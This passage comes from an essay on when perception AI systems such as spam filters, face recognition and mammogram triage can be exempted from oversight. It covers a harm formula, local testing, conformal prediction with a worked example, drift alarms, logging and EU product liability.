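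A test based on influence over a decision fits the pipeline best because it depends on what people do with an output. An employer can't avoid it by calling a ranking mere information. But the organization applying the test usually has a reason to find little influence. Federal agencies classify their own systems, and a California business judges whether its own reviewers are sufficiently involved. Without a comparison of decisions made with and without the software, a regulator can do little more than check whether the organization's explanation sounds plausible.

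Treating every model as subject to some oversight avoids this first judgement, because even an apparently harmless model goes on a list. This is the broadest trigger and could require the most work. The study's percentages imply that about 227 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 federal inventory were high-impact uses in operation. If a full set of answers about testing and oversight took 20 hours per entry, agencies would need about 72,000 hours to cover the whole inventory, but only about 4,500 to cover the 227. Recording who uses each entry's output and for what, at ten minutes per entry, would add about 600 hours. Most of the work under a broad trigger therefore comes from applying the full duties to every entry, not from keeping a list.

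None of the US decision-making rules described here would have covered the wrongful arrests in Fargo, Jacksonville or Detroit. Colorado's list leaves out policing, California's privacy rules apply to businesses, and the federal policy applies to federal agencies, not local police. Some states have separate laws on police face recognition. Maryland's 2024 law lets a match contribute to probable cause only if additional, independently obtained evidence supports it. Under such a rule, no one has to decide how much influence the software had, but a case like Robert Dillon's would still depend on whether a court accepted a photo lineup of lookalikes as independent evidence.

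## What would a safe exemption require?

The harm from a perception system's mistakes depends on several quantities that a regulator can ask about separately. For one use of the system, the expected harm in a year is roughly

$$\text{harm} = N \times e \times (1-c) \times h$$

where N is the number of outputs that someone acts on, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of mistakes that someone catches and undoes in time, and h is the harm from each of the others. If a system has several uses, each has its own total.

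A company's spam filter might check a million messages a year and wrongly hide 1,000. Staff recover 900 from the spam folder in time, and most of the other 100 lead only to an extra phone call. The personnel department also runs 5,000 job applications through the filter, which wrongly discards 100. Nobody checks the discarded applications, so 100 people lose the chance of a job. Both uses leave 100 uncaught mistakes, but only the spam filtering is a good candidate for exemption, because most of its mistakes do little harm.

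An exemption is easiest to defend when a system meets five conditions:

| Condition | Why it matters | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes downstream | Limits the harm from each mistake | Trace the output to the last action it can lead to, and describe the worst plausible result |
| Reversible errors | A mistake that someone undoes in time does little harm | Plant mistakes and measure how long people take to find and undo them |
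| Known uses | An unknown use adds harm that nobody has counted | List the people and programs with access, and make them renew it every year |
| Independent checks | They catch mistakes that the software can't | Count how many planted mistakes reviewers correct, and how many right answers they spoil |
| Error rates measured in the place of use | Cameras, patients and crowds differ between sites | Test on local cases, and report results for each group of people |

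Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. If a mistake only delays someone by a few seconds, counting complaints is probably enough measurement. But nothing makes up for not knowing how a system will be used, because an overseer can judge the other four conditions only for a particular use.

A system with low average harm can also cause severe harm in a single case. A face search might save thousands of hours of police work but put one innocent person in jail for months. A regulator should therefore refuse an exemption wherever a single uncaught mistake could plausibly kill, seriously injure or imprison someone, even if the average harm looks small.

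Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on time as well as on formal rights. A hidden email can usually wait until the next day, but police reached Kenwood High School 19 minutes after the false gun alert. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Angela Lipps, but she says she had already lost her home by then.

### Testing on local data

A hospital can test software on its own patients before relying on it. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, describe a "silent" trial in South Birmingham in which software read mammograms for eight months alongside the usual two human readers but took no part in their decisions. The clinic could then review the cases where the software and the readers disagreed.

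Google's mammography software shows why a large study elsewhere isn't enough. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care, and had to reset the threshold because the new data differed too much from the old. The X-ray machines may be one cause, since *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found large differences between devices.

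A local test also has to be big enough. If software makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, its true error rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. A clinic whose software catches all of 300 known cancers can therefore rule out a miss rate above about 1%. At the rate in the MASAI trial, about eight cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 300 new ones would take 37,500 screenings. Old scans with known outcomes are quicker, but they may come from machines the clinic has since replaced.

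### Letting the software abstain

Software can pass difficult cases to a person instead of guessing. Referring only the cases where the model assigns its answer a low probability can miss errors, because models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to correct for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard version, which works with any trained model.

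Suppose a tumour detector returns one probability for "tumour" and one for "no tumour". A hospital collects nine scans with known answers that the developer didn't use in training, and accepts an error rate α of 20%.

1. For each scan, the hospital subtracts the probability of the correct label from 1. If the scan shows a tumour and the detector gave "tumour" 0.90, the result is 0.10. Higher numbers mean worse mistakes.
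2. It sorts the nine results: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.65, 0.90.
3. It calculates which one to use as a cut-off, where n is the number of scans and the brackets mean rounding up:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

4. The eighth result is 0.65. For each new scan, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

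If a new scan has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, only the label "tumour" remains, so the software returns that answer. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, both labels remain, and the software refers the scan to a doctor.

The method works because a new scan from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the correct label is among those the software keeps. This holds even for a poor detector, although a poor one will refer far more scans.

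The guarantee is an average over all scans, including referred ones, for which the software's output always includes the correct label. If the software refers half the scans, up to 40% of its single answers could be wrong without breaking the 80% guarantee. The actual rate of correct outputs also varies with the scans the hospital collected. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 scans, which typically gives a rate between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

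Mistakes can also be concentrated in one group. In Angelopoulos and Bates' example, the software meets a 90% target by always including the correct label for 90% of people and never including it for the other 10%. Setting a separate cut-off for each group fixes this. Scans that show tumours also need their own cut-off, because if one scan in 100 shows a tumour, software that always answered "no tumour" would be right 99% of the time. But collecting 1,000 tumour scans would take about 125,000 screenings at the rate seen in MASAI, so most clinics would have to share data or accept less precision.

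Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested the method on prostate biopsies. Their software alone made 14 errors in classifying 794 biopsies as cancerous or benign. Using the method, it made one error and referred 175 biopsies (22%), or about 13 for every error avoided. On 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the software referred 80% of the biopsies. When grading how aggressive cancers were, with an 80% target, it gave a single correct grade for only 37% of them.

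Abstention helps only if the person who receives the referred case does better than the software. It also doesn't catch errors when a shortcut makes the model confident in a wrong answer. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax may be very sure that an untreated patient doesn't have one.

### Watching for drift

The conformal guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. When Olsson and colleagues used biopsies from other scanners and laboratories, error rates exceeded the promised limit. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, a system with a 90% target reached 90.4% on familiar data but 84.2% on another dataset. *The dashboard says “perfect”* reports a much worse failure in software that detects attacks on computer networks. On data from a different year, its main model reached only 15% to 38% against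 a 90% target.

The share of cases that software refers can still serve as an alarm, because an operator can see a jump immediately without knowing any correct answers. In the network experiment, the share should have been about 10% but rose to between 42% and 85% for the main model. Olsson and colleagues needed only 49 biopsies to detect a change of scanner, and 10 to 12 to detect a change of both laboratory and scanner.

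If software normally refers a share a of its cases, an operator with n cases a week could investigate when referrals exceed

$$n a + 3\sqrt{n a (1-a)}$$

At Olsson's rate of 22%, a laboratory with 200 biopsies a week would expect 44 referrals and investigate if there were 62 or more. A laboratory with only 20 biopsies a week would have to wait for a week with 10 or more referrals, over double the usual share, or combine several weeks of data.

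The answers a system still gives after an alarm may be unsafe. When the network software moved from 2017 to 2018 data, 98% of the answers it still gave were right, but only 42% were when it moved from 2018 to 2017 data. Abstention held up better in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, where it flagged 112 of the 129 lymphoma samples that the ordinary model had misclassified in new data. An operator can't know in advance how reliable the remaining answers will be, so someone has to check a sample of them after every alarm. Someone also has to check samples regularly when there is no alarm, because the correct answers can change while the inputs look the same.

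### Logs and notice of new uses

A log protects people only if someone reads it, and a useful one records the model version, the threshold, the score, who received it, what they did and how the case turned out. An overseer can use these records to estimate every quantity in the harm formula except the harm itself. Crash investigators used similar records to show that Uber's car had discarded a pedestrian's movement history.

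Logs of faces or scans also create a privacy risk, so an operator should keep a reference to the image where possible and delete it on a schedule. For a spam filter, logging one message in 1,000 may be enough. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that organisations may not know who will later ask them for an explanation, and so may not know what to keep.

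Users could also notify a supplier when they put its model to a new use, so that the supplier could warn them about known faults and coming updates. In the earlier example, where a hospital's scheduling department borrowed tumour scores, a notice would have let the developer warn the department before changing the scale. AI services typically check little about who their customers are or what they intend, so Cobbe and colleagues suggest screening similar to banks' "know your customer" checks.

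These checks reach only one or two steps along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition for universities. Amazon could know the software company without knowing what a university does when the software flags a student. There is also little evidence about how well notices would work, partly because, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between suppliers and users.

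### What makers and users can't see

An organisation can see only part of its own supply chain, and Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". The maker of a general embedding model knows how it trained the model but not whether customers will use it to sort holiday photographs or rank job applicants. An employer who ranks applicants with it knows the use but usually can't inspect the model or its training data, and the maker may update the model without warning. Often nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment is arguably the wrong approach for such systems.

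That criticism goes too far for perception systems, because users can learn a lot by testing them from outside, for example by changing the names on CVs or scanning the same tissue on two machines. These tests can't find every fault, but they can find the ones that matter most for a particular use. The criticism is stronger where a small user lacks the staff or labelled data to run them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could prevent. For a cancer detector built on a pathology embedding model, the embedding model's maker could test whether images from the same hospital cluster and retrain the model if they do. The detector company could measure how this clustering affects diagnosis, and the hospital could watch for changes after it buys a new scanner. Each party could carry out its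 own duty, but someone would still have to test the whole pipeline.

### Who pays for a defect

Liability gives companies a reason to look for faults even without inspections by a regulator. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) confirms that this includes AI systems and software supplied as an online service. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

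Several provisions suit perception systems well. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so manufacturers gain less protection from describing a product's purpose narrowly than they do under the AI Act. If a product exists to prevent harm, its failure to do so counts when courts judge whether it is defective. A radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, and a contract can't exclude that liability.

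The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. A patient harmed by a cancer detector could also claim against the embedding model's maker if the model made the detector defective. The model's maker isn't liable if it proves that the detector's design or the detector company's instructions caused the defect. The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into its product is still liable for the product.

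The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A rejected job applicant would normally get nothing under it, and neither would someone jailed after a wrong match, unless being jailed caused such an injury. The patient also has to suspect the software. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses, but the company only has to disclose evidence it has. An exemption from record-keeping could therefore weaken liability as well as oversight.

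The new rules apply to products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, so many existing detectors will stay under older law. National parliaments also have to pass their own versions. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for its full protection.

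A separate AI Liability Directive might have covered more kinds of harm, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split.

### Four systems

| System | Could be exempt from | Should still have | Exemption ends when |
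|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Strict legal tier, alignment testing, outside assessment | A spam folder and a count of wrongly hidden messages | It deletes messages unseen, or someone uses its scores to judge people |
| Phone face unlock | Strict legal tier, monitoring of each phone | Security tests before sale and after updates, with results by group | Another service relies on the match without a second check |
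| Mammogram triage | Tests for hidden aims, if the model is narrow and learned from fixed data | Product-safety assessment, local validation, drift monitoring and follow-up of missed cancers | The developer replaces it with a general model or tunes it to doctors' reactions |
| Public embedding model | Assessment of every possible use by its maker | Published faults, version history and a way to report problems | The maker promotes or learns of a high-stakes use |

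The spam filter meets the conditions because its users see most of its mistakes and can undo them. Face unlock is less clear because owners can type a passcode when the phone fails to recognize them, but may never find out that it opened for a stranger. Nobody can measure how often this happens on a single phone, so the manufacturer has to measure it in advance, including for the owner's close relatives.

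Mammogram triage fails the criteria for both stakes and reversibility. A missed cancer may go unnoticed for two years, and by then it may be harder to treat. If a radiologist still reads every image, as in MASAI, they can catch the software's errors, but how reliably they do so depends on how much the software influences them. The narrow exemption in the table would save some testing without removing protections that matter to patients.

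The embedding model can't meet the known-uses condition at release, so its maker should be exempt only from the work it can't do. Each company that builds on the model should have to qualify separately. An app that groups holiday photographs could be exempt, but a CV ranker using the same embeddings would not be.

### Cost, breadth and paperwork

Small developers have good reason to worry about cost, but this justifies helping them with testing more than it justifies an exemption, because a tumour that software misses is just as dangerous when the developer is small. Januschewsky, who is about to release a first app to outside testers, argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. Testing also takes small developers more time per customer. If labelling 3,000 cases takes 50 hours, a developer with two customers spends 25 hours on each,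 while one with 2,000 customers spends a minute and a half on each. Public bodies could reduce the difference by providing shared test sets. The liability directive also lets a larger manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software supplier, although an injured person could still sue the supplier.

Critics could also object that applying five conditions to every classifier, including those that focus cameras or sort parcels, would create too much paperwork for regulators. That would defeat the purpose of an exemption. A regulator could avoid this by automatically exempting classifiers whose outputs don't affect decisions about individuals or physical safety. Developers of other classifiers would have to show that their systems meet the conditions. Some developers would wrongly assume that their systems qualify automatically, so a new use or a pattern of complaints should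 trigger a review.

The objection that paperwork may not improve safety is harder to answer. Cobbe and colleagues warned that if the law makes users vouch for models they can't inspect, some will pretend they can. The US Justice Department's 32 identical justifications suggest that officials also write what the form requires. Regulators would learn more from tests that an operator can fail, such as counting how many of 50 planted mistakes reviewers catch, and could repeat some of these tests themselves. Even accurate figures go out of date, as the network software's 90% target did when the data changed. Each exemption could therefore expire after a year, or after any change of model, threshold or use, unless the operator supplies new results from the same site.
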